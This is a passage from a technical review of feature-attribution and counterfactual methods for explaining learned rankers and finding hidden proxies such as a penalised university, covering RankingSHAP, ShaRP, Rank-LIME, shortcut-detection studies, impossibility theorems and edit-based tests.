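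| International: universities with different grading scales | University matters more than in the average query | yes | no | no |
| Penalised: adds a strong candidate from the penalised university | University matters more than in the average query | yes | no | no |

All three methods exposed the favoured university, but only RankingSHAP exposed the penalised one. The candidate from the penalised university had the best record of the four, but the model's rules lowered their score from 2.27 to 1.59, which put them third. Pointwise SHAP also failed on the qualified query. It gave the requirements a high attribution because meeting them greatly raised every candidate's score, but this made no difference to the order.

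RankingSHAP's attribution for the university also rose in the international query, where the ranker had a legitimate use for the university: converting grades between scales. One candidate had a German grade of 1, the best possible, and another had a Dutch grade of 8 out of 10. These cannot be compared with an American 3.0 without knowing the universities. A large attribution for the university therefore does not by itself prove a fault, and a reviewer also has to check which grading scales the candidates' universities use. In the penalised query, all four candidates came from universities with the same scale, so rescaling could not explain why the university mattered more.

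A feature that is identical for all candidates can still get a positive attribution. In the average query, all candidates came from the same university, but Heuss and colleagues still expected the university to get a small positive value because of masking. If the background row contains a German university, where 1 is the best grade and 4 the worst passing one, substituting it reverses the meaning of every grade and can change the order. In a plain weighted sum, a feature that all candidates share would get exactly zero. Heuss and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attributions between queries instead of reading them in isolation. A reviewer might look for queries where a normally important feature, such as the job requirements, matters little, and then check whether there is an innocent reason.

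The test was small, and Heuss and colleagues judged the results against their own rough expectations of what should matter. They also knew where they had put the biases, so the test doesn't show whether attributions would lead reviewers to a proxy they had no reason to suspect.

### Choosing what to explain

For many rankers, there are better options than Kendall's tau over the whole list. Since tau weights all pairs equally, a proxy that only reshuffles the first few places of a long list gets a small attribution. If people see only the first ten results, it makes more sense to count only pairs that involve those ten. Heuss and colleagues also describe versions that measure how far one chosen document moves or how two groups of documents rank relative to each other. They suggest future work on whether listwise attributions can identify biases.

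Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, use NDCG, a standard measure of search quality, as the value of a feature set. It adds up the relevance grades of the items, with less weight for lower positions, and divides by the best possible total:

NDCG = Σᵢ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), divided by the same sum for the ideal order

where relᵢ is the relevance grade of the item in position i. First place has a weight of 1 and tenth place a weight of 0.29, so changes near the top count most. Pliatsika and colleagues object that this ties the method to relevance for a particular query, which makes it less general.

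The two groups also disagree about theory. Heuss and colleagues say that RankingSHAP inherits the axioms that define Shapley values, whereas the RankSHAP paper proposes axioms for rankings and concludes that RankingSHAP and Rank-LIME do not satisfy all of them. Both could be right, because the Shapley axioms hold for whatever number the reviewer feeds into the formula but don't guarantee that this number summarizes the ranking well.

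Someone who wants to know why one applicant was rejected needs an attribution for that applicant. ShaRP, the method of Pliatsika and colleagues, masks the features of a single item and leaves its competitors as they are. It can explain the item's score, its rank or whether it made the top k. They applied it to a ranking of 189 American computer science departments by publications in four areas. Texas A&M came 34th. Interdisciplinary research contributed most to its score and theory counted against it. For its rank, the contributions were:

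| Area | Places gained |
|---|---|
| Systems | 20.78 |
| AI | 19.52 |
| Interdisciplinary | 18.71 |
| Theory | 1.95 |

The attributions add up to 60.96 places, which moves the department from the middle of the list, at 94.5, to about 34th. The attribution for Theory changed sign because a few departments with very high scores raise the average score but not the average rank.

Pliatsika and colleagues also used ShaRP to explain two learned rankers. They trained both on the sex, race and weight-lifting ability of job applicants to a moving company, then explained the ranks of 100 people in a test set of 2,000. The XGBoost ranker did not appear to use sex, but race moved applicants up by roughly 400 places in much of the list. The LightGBM ranker relied heavily on both sex and race. A reviewer therefore can't assume that findings about one ranker apply to its replacement, even if both learned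 from the same data. Pliatsika and colleagues then retrained both rankers on a version of the data that an earlier study had adjusted to reduce bias. Race remained important in both, and sex remained important in the LightGBM ranker.

For reward models, the natural unit to explain is a pair of answers. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022) points out that feeding both items of a pair into ordinary SHAP gives two values for every feature, such as one for the length of each answer. ShaRP avoids this by using one item as the background for the other. When a feature of the first item is hidden, it takes the second item's value, so only features that differ between the two can get credit.

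Exact attributions can be slow to compute. ShaRP took 33 minutes to explain one person's rank in a census dataset of about 3,500 people with ten features each. Using a background sample of 20 people and reusing earlier model outputs cut this to under ten seconds, and the attributions still added up to almost the right rank.

### Text rankers

LIME, an older alternative to SHAP, makes many small changes to an input, fits a linear model to the results, and uses that model's weights as the attributions. Rank-LIME extends this to ranked lists. It changes how often words occur in the documents, ranks the altered documents, and fits the weights to reproduce the new orders, giving more influence to versions closer to the original. It changes words together if they tend to occur together in the training data, which avoids some unrealistic documents. Rank-LIME fits the weights using smooth approximations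 to ranking measures, because Kendall's tau changes only when two items swap and so can't guide the fitting.

Rank-LIME was tested on 50 queries from MS MARCO, a web search dataset, with ten documents each. The test used the eight most important words to rebuild each ranking and compared the result with the real order. For a ranker based on BERT, the average tau was 0.47, compared with 0.39 for averaging separate attributions for each document and 0.19 for random weights. Ten documents form 45 pairs, so Rank-LIME ordered about 33 pairs correctly, compared with 31 for averaging and 27 for random weights. That is an improvement, but a linear explanation that gets about a quarter of the pairs wrong could easily omit a proxy that the ranker uses. Rank-LIME did better on BM25, a classic formula based on word counts, with a tau of 0.61.

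Single words may also be the wrong unit for dense retrievers, which turn whole passages into vectors. *Listwise Explanation of Embedding-Based Rankings via Semantic Chunk Grouping* (Kim, Yoo and Kwak, 2026) groups related chunks of text from different documents and treats each group as one feature. Masking a group removes related evidence from all the documents at once.

### How accurate the estimates are

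Heuss and colleagues compared the methods on two public search datasets, MQ2008 (800 queries, 46 features) and MSLR-10k (10,000 queries, 136 features). They trained a tree-based ranker on each and estimated the correct attributions, with tau as the value, from 65,536 samples per explanation. The table gives the average number of places by which each method misplaced the most important features in its ordering by importance.

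| Method | MQ2008, top 3 features | MQ2008, top 10 | MSLR-10k, top 3 | MSLR-10k, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.1 | 18.6 | 66.9 | 62.9 |
| Pointwise SHAP, averaged | 2.7 | 5.8 | 24.1 | 27.1 |
| Pointwise LIME, averaged | 10.9 | 13.9 | 13.4 | 16.6 |
| Rank-LIME, averaged | 1.2 | 6.2 | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

RankingSHAP won easily, but the comparison favours it. The "correct" attributions were themselves Shapley values of tau, which RankingSHAP estimates and most of its rivals do not. The results show that RankingSHAP gets close to these values with fewer samples, but not that these values are what a reviewer needs. The Rank-LIME in the table is also a reimplementation that changes each feature of each document separately, without the original's correlated changes.

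RankingSHAP was much less accurate for the less important features, which also matter for finding proxies. Over all 136 features of MSLR-10k, it misplaced features by 26.4 places on average, compared with 45.3 for random guesses. Many of these features probably have almost no effect, in which case their order hardly matters, but a proxy that matters only slightly in a given query could easily be among them.

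Other comparisons are less favourable to methods made for ranking. *Local Point-wise Explanations of LambdaMART* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström, 2024) compared explanations of a widely used tree-based ranker. Ranking-specific methods did better on one measure of faithfulness, but general methods were often best on three others.

Correlated features cause a different problem, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* lists among the known weaknesses of Shapley values. Suppose, in the example of the two applicants, that ten separate columns of A's application hint at the penalised university, such as a campus address and a student society, and that any one of them is enough to trigger the penalty. The ranker behaves exactly as before, but the attribution is now split among the ten columns. Each gets 0.11 instead of 1.5, which is hardly larger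 in size than merit's −0.09, so a reviewer reading the list of features would see nothing remarkable. Masking the ten columns as a group brings the attribution back to 1.5, but the reviewer has to know which columns belong together.

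## How well attributions expose a proxy that nobody suspected

RankingSHAP exposed a penalty that the researchers had written into a hiring model themselves, but a reviewer of a real ranker usually doesn't know which proxies it has learned. To test whether attributions help such a reviewer, researchers train a model to rely on a shortcut they chose, then check whether the attributions would reveal it to someone who doesn't know about it. Most of these tests use image classifiers, and a few use text or tabular models.

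### Tags, stripes and blur

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a model meant to detect arthritis from knee X-rays. The model instead relies on a tag that the hospital puts on its scans, and the engineer has to discover this from explanations of the model's output.

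To recreate the problem, the researchers trained classifiers to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, grade arthritis in knees and identify dog breeds. In the training data, they added an artefact (a small tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class only. For example, every hand X-ray of a child just before puberty might carry the tag "MGH".

They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut by adding the artefact to images that a model had put in other classes and counting how often the model switched to the artefact's class. They called a model spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for all three artefacts.

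The study covered four attribution methods, each of which produces a heatmap of the pixels that matter:

- Gradient measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.
- Guided Backprop computes gradients but discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

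Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using SSIM, a measure of how alike two images look, with 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the scores for hand X-rays:

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tag: spurious model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
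| Unknown tag: spurious and normal models, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: spurious and normal models, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm: normal model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Known blur: spurious model on blurred images, against a map of the blurred area | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

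A high score is good in the rows for known artefacts and bad in the others. The methods did fairly well at highlighting a tag that the researchers knew was there, and badly with the blur. (Another table in the paper's appendix seems to report the same comparison for blur, with scores from 0.49 to 0.92, so the blur result is less certain than it looks.)

Heatmaps often gave false alarms, highlighting the tag even when the model ignored it, presumably because a tag is conspicuous. On the dog photographs, the Gradient heatmaps of normal models matched the map of the tag with a score of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for models that relied on the tag. Someone looking at these heatmaps could not tell the two kinds of model apart.

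### Do the scores for unknown artefacts support the conclusion?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions do not reveal an unknown artefact. They argue that a reviewer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at untagged images, and will notice nothing wrong if a spurious model's heatmaps for these images resemble a normal model's.

However, Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored between 0.32 and 0.42 in the tag test across the three tasks, which is weak similarity or barely above it on the paper's scale. Only Guided Backprop, at 0.64 to 0.75, clearly fits the conclusion. Taken at face value, most of the scores suggest that learning the shortcut changed the heatmaps a good deal, even for images without the tag.

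A reviewer may still be unable to use this difference. Two normal models trained from different random starting weights may also produce quite different heatmaps, and the published scores include no such comparison. A reviewer also usually has only one model, with no normal counterpart to compare it with. The scores alone therefore don't show whether attributions can expose an unknown artefact.

A simpler difficulty is that a heatmap can't highlight something that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment with a patch planted in the training images as a shortcut. The researchers applied Grad-CAM, another heatmap method, to a misclassified test image that had no patch, so the heatmap could not show one. They recommend tracing the error back to the training images instead. Likewise, a text ranker's attributions can highlight a phrase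 only for queries where some document contains it.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess the dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. Others saw one of two different kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly the output responds to a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images, and influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The researchers warned some participants about possible artefacts and left the others blinded. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

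| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Blinded users who saw explanations gave the spurious models a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group. The paper reports this result as statistically significant for all three methods, so the explanations made people more cautious. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so Adebayo and colleagues are right that blinded users did not clearly reject the spurious models. A release process that relied on these users would probably have let some of the models through.

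Influence functions also lowered the blinded rating of normal models to 3, so they may have made people suspicious of every model. The only group to reject the spurious models had both a warning and TCAV, which can test for a tag directly once somebody thinks of it. TCAV scores for other concepts, such as the bones that a radiologist would examine, didn't reveal that a model relied on the tag.

### A classifier in place of the human reader

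Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They asked whether explanations contain any information about an artefact, even if people can't see it. For each artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to identify which kind had produced each explanation. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing gives 0.5.

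The experiments used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three artefacts: a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. The table gives the scores for Integrated Gradients. "Unaffected images" had no artefact and came from classes whose training images never had one.

| Dataset and images | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, all images | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
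| dSprites, unaffected images | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 3dshapes, all images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 3dshapes, unaffected images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier almost always recognised a spurious model, even from heatmaps of images that had nothing to do with the artefact. A person would see nothing odd in these heatmaps. The two other kinds of explanation also beat guessing in every test. Over all images, explanations based on influential training images scored 0.68 to 0.89, and those based on concepts scored 0.57 to 0.74.

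Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the measure that Adebayo and colleagues used for unknown artefacts. They built an ideal heatmap, which highlights the stripe (or the place where it would be) whenever a spurious model should respond to it, and a useless heatmap of random noise. On the earlier measure, where low is good, the ideal heatmap scored 0.991 and the random one 0.996. On Cardozo and colleagues' own measure, the scores were 0.823 and 0.512. This shows that heatmap similarity can be a poor guide to usefulness, although the two groups must have computed similarity differently, because Adebayo and colleagues estimated that two images of random noise have a similarity below 0.00023.

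Both papers can be right, because "unknown" has a different meaning in each. The classifier learned from 140 models, each labelled for whether it relied on the artefact that the classifier would later have to detect. A reviewer has only one model, and it has no such label. To use the method on a ranker, a developer would have to train dozens of versions with a planted proxy and dozens without it, and the resulting classifier might recognise only proxies like the planted one. The experiments do show that attributions contain information about the proxy, at least for simple images. Tools that read a model's internal activations try to use such hidden information.

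### Rare shortcuts in text

Text attributions are easier to read than heatmaps because a reviewer can see which words the model relied on. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews, with one name appearing only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, an old and small language model, to classify the reviews by sentiment.

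The model learned to rely on the actors' names even when few training reviews contained them. When the names were in 0.3% of the training reviews, putting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. When the names were in 1%, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor.

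Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether attributions to the planted name were larger than attributions to a random name in the same review. LIME and a new method based on the model's attention heads separated the two better than Integrated Gradients did. The new method also needs only one run of the model per review, whereas LIME needed 3,000. However, the researchers knew which name to check. If planted names are as rare in the sampled reviews as in the training data (0.3%), someone who reads the attributions for 100 random reviews has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰). They would then have to recognise the name as a spurious proxy, rather than assume that people liked the actor's films.

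The results may not hold for other shortcuts. Eshuijs and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bastings and colleagues, in which each attribution method's success varied with the type of shortcut and depended heavily on the method's settings. Another earlier approach was to find spurious words automatically by comparing attributions between datasets. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this assumes at least one dataset is free of the pattern, which is rarely true if the same annotation methods produced them all.

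*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, reports that evaluations with experts on deployed tasks remain rare. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026) studies a ranker that predicts which products a customer will buy again. The researchers had a language model name the important features, then masked those features to see whether they carried information that the ranking needed, rather than trusting any one attribution method as the truth. Masking is a sensible check on any attribution, but it only covers features that the explanation has already named.

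### A theorem about attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attribution methods can't guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have:

- **Completeness.** As with Shapley values, the attributions add up to the gap between the output for this item and the average output over the background data, or baseline: Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].
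- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a score responds when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value. The reviewer sees only the attributions and uses some rule to decide, such as flagging the feature if its attribution is above a threshold. For every such rule,

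sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity

Sensitivity is the detection rate the rule guarantees across models that respond to the feature in a given way. The right-hand side is the rule's highest false alarm rate across models that do not respond to it. A coin toss already makes the two sides equal, because it flags half of the features in each group.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline lies outside the range the reviewer asks about. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any of the ways under consideration inside that range and follow different straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. Attributions are reliable for linear models, which do not meet it.

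A model f with one feature, t, shows how attributions fail. Suppose the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1 and the item has t = 0. Completeness alone then requires the attribution to equal f(0) minus the average of f over the baseline.

| Scorer | f(0) | Average of f | Attribution | Does the score respond to t near 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(t) = t | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| f(t) = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
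| f(t) = 0 up to a distance of 0.5 from zero, then rising with slope 1 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 | no |

The first two scorers get the same attribution, although only f(t) = t responds to the feature. The last scorer gets a nonzero attribution, although it does not respond to the feature near the item. The attribution depends on the model's behavior far from the item, so the proof works by altering the model outside the range until the attribution takes the required value.

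The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the features with large attributions were the ones that most affected the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

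These experiments concern small changes, but reviewers sometimes care about large ones. For example, someone who suspects that a ranker uses postcodes wants to know what happens when an applicant's postcode is replaced with a completely different one. SHAP compares the item with such distant values, so it may be more useful for this than the experiments suggest. The theorem also doesn't directly cover yes-or-no columns, because they can't vary continuously.

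### Does the theorem apply to ranked lists?

The theorem applies to pointwise attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model's output for one input at a time, so how far the theorem extends to listwise attributions has to be inferred. It does not seem to carry over unchanged, because the proof requires outputs that can take a wide range of values, while Kendall's tau is bounded and changes only in jumps. The simple example also fails in the listwise case. If a ranker sorts candidates by t and their values differ, masking t leaves them all tied, so tau falls from 1 to 0 and t gets full credit.

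The choice of background data can hide a proxy from a listwise attribution. Suppose applicants A and B have merit 2 and 1, and neither has a gap in employment. The ranker sorts by merit but makes the score negative for anyone with a gap of one to three months. If A had a two-month gap, A would fall below B. But if everyone in the background data has a gap of at least a year, masking the gap never changes the order, so its attribution is exactly 0. More varied background data would reveal the problem, but a reviewer who doesn't suspect the gap has no particular reason to check whether the data covers short gaps.

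If a ranker sorts applicants by a single feature, that feature gets an attribution of about 0 for the rank of the applicant in the middle of the list, because replacing the applicant's value with a typical one would leave them near the middle. A reviewer who examined only applicants near the middle could therefore miss a feature that decides the whole ranking.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest an alternative that avoids attributions altogether: change the feature many times, run the model each time, and flag the feature if the output changes. This never raises a false alarm about whether the model responds. If the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, the chance of detecting a response of size ε somewhere in a range of width δ is at least

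1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

after n random tries. The reason is that a response of size ε can't be a sudden spike. It has to occupy a certain part of the range, so random tries will eventually land on it. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tries give a detection rate of 92%. A reviewer could test 136 separate columns this way with 680 runs per item, without suspecting any column in particular.

The number of runs needed rises steeply if the model responds only to combinations of features. For ten features together, with the same settings, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at about 20,000 for a detection rate above 90%. Proxies spread over many columns are therefore also hard to find with this method. The guarantee also doesn't cover rankers built from decision trees, because their scores jump at certain values, so no L exists.

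### Proxies in correlated columns

Correlated features also cause problems for attribution methods other than Shapley values. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, conclude that no ordering of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear (very strongly correlated). SHAP explanations also depend on how a developer represents the features, according to *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025).

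A low attribution for a protected attribute therefore provides little reassurance. *FairLint-DL* (2026) presents a tool that checks neural networks for unfairness. On the Adult income dataset, race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but one racial group received favourable predictions only 56% as often as the other. The paper suggests that race influenced the predictions through correlated proxies. This is plausible, but the gap in outcomes doesn't prove it, because legitimate predictors of income may also differ between the groups. The tool also trains its own network instead of examining the model the user intends to release, so its findings may not apply to that model.

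Someone can also manipulate attributions to hide a proxy, so a reviewer should not accept a vendor's attributions as proof that a ranker doesn't rely on one.

### Recognising a proxy in a correct explanation

Even a perfectly accurate attribution helps only if the reader understands what the feature stands for. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 350 people recruited online. Participants saw profiles of loan applicants with a model's prediction of whether each would repay on time, then made their own prediction. The researchers had biased the model against women. Among the applicants shown, it predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time.

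For some participants, the profiles and the model included the applicant's gender. For others, they included the applicant's university instead, and the model penalised women's colleges. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The model was a logistic regression, a weighted sum turned into a probability, so the researchers could read these contributions directly from its weights. Errors in estimating the attributions therefore could not explain any failure to notice the bias.

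The charts helped participants notice unfairness when the model used gender, but had no significant effect when the model used university. In both cases, participants who saw the charts predicted timely repayment for fewer women than those who didn't. The charts seem to have made the biased predictions more convincing. One participant justified a prediction for an applicant from a women's college by writing, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

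After ten profiles, the researchers told participants that the model was biased. They also told some of those in the university group how strongly each college was associated with gender. The results for university were:

| Change | Did people see the model as less fair? | Did their own decisions become fairer to women? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding charts | no | no, less fair |
| Without charts, disclosing the bias | no | no |
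| Without charts, disclosing the bias and the link between college and gender | yes | no |
| With charts, disclosing the bias | partly | yes |
| With charts, disclosing the bias and the link between college and gender | yes | yes |

"Partly" means that people rated the model as less fair but did not cite unfairness significantly more often as a reason for disagreeing with it. The improvements in the last two rows mostly offset the harm the charts had done. People who had both charts and disclosures were better at noticing the bias than people who had neither, but their decisions were not significantly fairer.

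The participants were members of the public who judged one applicant at a time. A professional reviewer with time to study the whole model might do better, but can still easily make the same mistake with an unfamiliar feature. Where the developer has the data, printing each feature's correlation with the protected attributes next to its attribution would help. A reviewer who saw a large negative attribution for a particular college, for example, would also see that nearly all of its students are women.

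## Editing inputs and measuring the change in rank

A counterfactual test is the most direct way to find out whether a ranker uses a suspected proxy. The reviewer changes one property of an input, keeps the rest as fixed as possible, and measures the change in score or rank. Ravuru and Srivastava used this test on text classifiers in the last step of UNMASK. It works best for properties of items, such as a document's length, wording, formatting, or the position of the answer in the text. Changing an applicant's sex or race is harder because many other characteristics are correlated with them.

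### Designing the test

1. Take real queries with their real candidates, and pick one item from each list. Include lists where two items nearly tie, because a small change in score can alter the order only there.
2. Make an edited copy of the item that differs in one property, such as the same article without its bullet points.
3. Check that the edit changed this property and nothing else that matters.
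4. Make a placebo copy, which has a similar amount of rewriting but keeps the property.
5. Put each copy into the list in turn, leave the competitors alone, and record the item's score, its rank and its margin over the neighbouring items.
6. Run the unedited list several times to see how much the results vary by themselves.
7. Test whether the differences between edited and placebo copies could be due to chance.

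The usual choice for the last step is a paired t-test. For each item i, take the difference between its two copies, then divide the average difference by its standard error:

dᵢ = s(edited copy) − s(placebo copy)

t = mean(d) / (SD(d) / √n)

where SD is the standard deviation and n the number of items. With a few hundred items, a t above 2 or below −2 would occur only about 5% of the time if the edit made no difference.

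Recording both score and rank is useful because scores can change a good deal without affecting the order. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) reports that a seven-level scale for rating humour lowered one model's scores by an average of 7.6 points out of 100 but hardly changed the order of the texts.

Language models that rank items by reading the whole list at once tend to favour items in certain positions. *GEO-Bench* (2026) deals with this by shuffling each list into ten random orders and taking the item's median rank. The original and edited lists use the same ten orders, so the shuffling can't cause a difference in median rank between them.

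### Placebos and repeat runs

Agrawal and Mamidi's study shows why the placebo is necessary. They tested three models (Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider) that judge texts with a choice or a score and no explanation. In one test, they added notes to two summaries, labeling one as written by a human and the other as written by an AI. The placebo notes did not name a source. These notes alone changed Jev's probability of choosing one of the summaries by 4.7 percentage points. Comparing "a human wrote this" with no note at all would have combined this effect with the effect of the stated authorship.

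Repeat runs give a baseline for noise. When the researchers sent the same request again, Jev and Clef Flash changed their choice in 1.7% to 3.2% of pairs, and Perplexity Decider almost never did. A model that gives very consistent answers can still be easy to sway. When the researchers swapped notes saying that 80% of earlier readers had preferred one text and 20% the other, Perplexity Decider changed its choice in 40% of pairs of jokes and other short texts.

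Even a simple edit can change two things at once. If a reviewer swaps two texts labelled A and B but leaves the labels in place, each text gets a new position and a new letter. Agrawal and Mamidi separated these by running all four combinations. If p(1A) is the probability of choosing a text when it comes first with the letter A, then

effect of coming first = [p(1A) + p(1B) − p(2A) − p(2B)] / 2

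effect of the letter B = [p(1B) + p(2B) − p(1A) − p(2A)] / 2

For Clef Flash on summaries, coming first had an effect of 0.0 points and the letter B had an effect of 8.2 points. A simple swap would have made the 8.2 points look like a preference for the second position.

Rewriting experiments also need a control. *CHASE* (2026) studies documents rewritten over 20 rounds to suit a ranker. On news articles, a measure of how well the ranking matched quality fell by 0.104. It still fell by 0.036 when the rewriter targeted random features instead, so about a third of the decline might have come from rewriting of any kind.

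Language models make it easy to edit text, but they often correct other things at the same time. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves part of this problem by rewriting twice. One example tests whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score. A review that started with a vowel and contained many typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions lack typos, so comparing them gives the right answer, that the vowel has no effect.

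The researchers then added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more, the estimate from a single rewrite fell further below zero, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed close to zero. The method assumes that accidental changes are equally likely in both directions of rewriting and that their effect on the score adds to the property's effect. It could therefore fail for length if, for example, the rewriting model makes mistakes when it lengthens an answer but not when it shortens one. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

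### Checking the edits

*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (Yang and Wang, 2026) gives a good idea of how often edits go wrong. It examines two models that predict whether a machine-learning conference will accept a paper. A language model rewrote papers to make them more convincing without changing the facts or the strength of the claims. Software then checked that numbers, equations and citations were unchanged, and another language model, which could not see the scores, judged whether the meaning had changed.

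None of the 28 rewrites of whole papers passed. Some dropped a hedge or presented planned work as finished. About 70% of single-paragraph edits passed. One of the researchers then checked a sample without seeing the scores and found that all 20 paragraph rewrites in it were valid.

Deleting evidence was harder. Only 102 of 198 deletions passed the automatic checks. The researcher reviewed a sample of 20 of those and judged 6 invalid because they left behind things like an empty heading or a count of experiments that no longer matched the text. If the score falls after such an edit, either the missing evidence or the broken text could be the cause. The placebo, which deleted a similar amount of background material, was also imperfect because conferences expect papers to discuss earlier work, and a paper without that discussion may deserve a lower score.

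Yang and Wang planned to run the models at reduced numerical precision, but rounding errors obscured the small changes in score, so they had to rescore everything at full precision. A reviewer who sees tiny changes should check for rounding errors before interpreting the changes.

They also found that a reviewer can't save money by testing a cheaper model in place of the real one. They trained a simple classifier on word and document features, and its ranking of the original papers had a correlation of 0.72 with that of one of the two predictors. But the classifier and that predictor did not detectably agree on which edits raised a paper's score (an average correlation of −0.008).

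### When no edit changes the order

Suppose a reviewer makes 300 independent edits and none of them changes the order. If the true rate of changes is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. For n edits, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Small samples prove much less. From 20 valid rewrites out of 20, Yang and Wang could conclude only that fewer than 13.9% of such rewrites were invalid.

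The bound applies only to the property and kind of input tested. If removing bullet points from 300 English news articles doesn't change their rank, removing them from product pages still might. The bound also requires independent edits, so ten edits to each of 30 articles provide less evidence than one edit to each of 300. Agrawal and Mamidi adjusted their confidence intervals for texts that appeared more than once.

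If the ranker's output varies between runs, a test in which no lists change may be impossible. With changes in 3% of repeat runs, a reviewer should expect about nine changes in 300 lists even if the property has no effect, so the reviewer has to compare the rate for edited copies with the rate for placebos. A rate just below 1% can still matter, because it would mean up to 10,000 changed lists a day for a ranker that sorts a million.

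Testing many properties means that some will seem to matter by chance. Agrawal and Mamidi ran 369 tests in their main analysis and corrected for this with a stricter variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that allows for dependence between tests.

### Short, early, repeated and literal matches

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested several dense retrievers on pairs of constructed documents. They started from Re-DocRED, a collection of texts annotated with facts such as "Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich", and used a template to turn each fact into a query ("Where was Albert Einstein educated?"). The evidence for each fact is a sentence in the source text that names both the subject and the answer. They built the documents from this evidence and other sentences known not to contain the answer. Each test used 250 queries.

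| Preference | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Short | The evidence alone | The evidence, then the rest of the article |
| Early | The evidence at the start | The evidence at the end |
| Repeated | The evidence and two sentences that name the subject | The evidence and two sentences that do not |
| Literal | Uses the same short name for the subject as the query | Uses a longer name |

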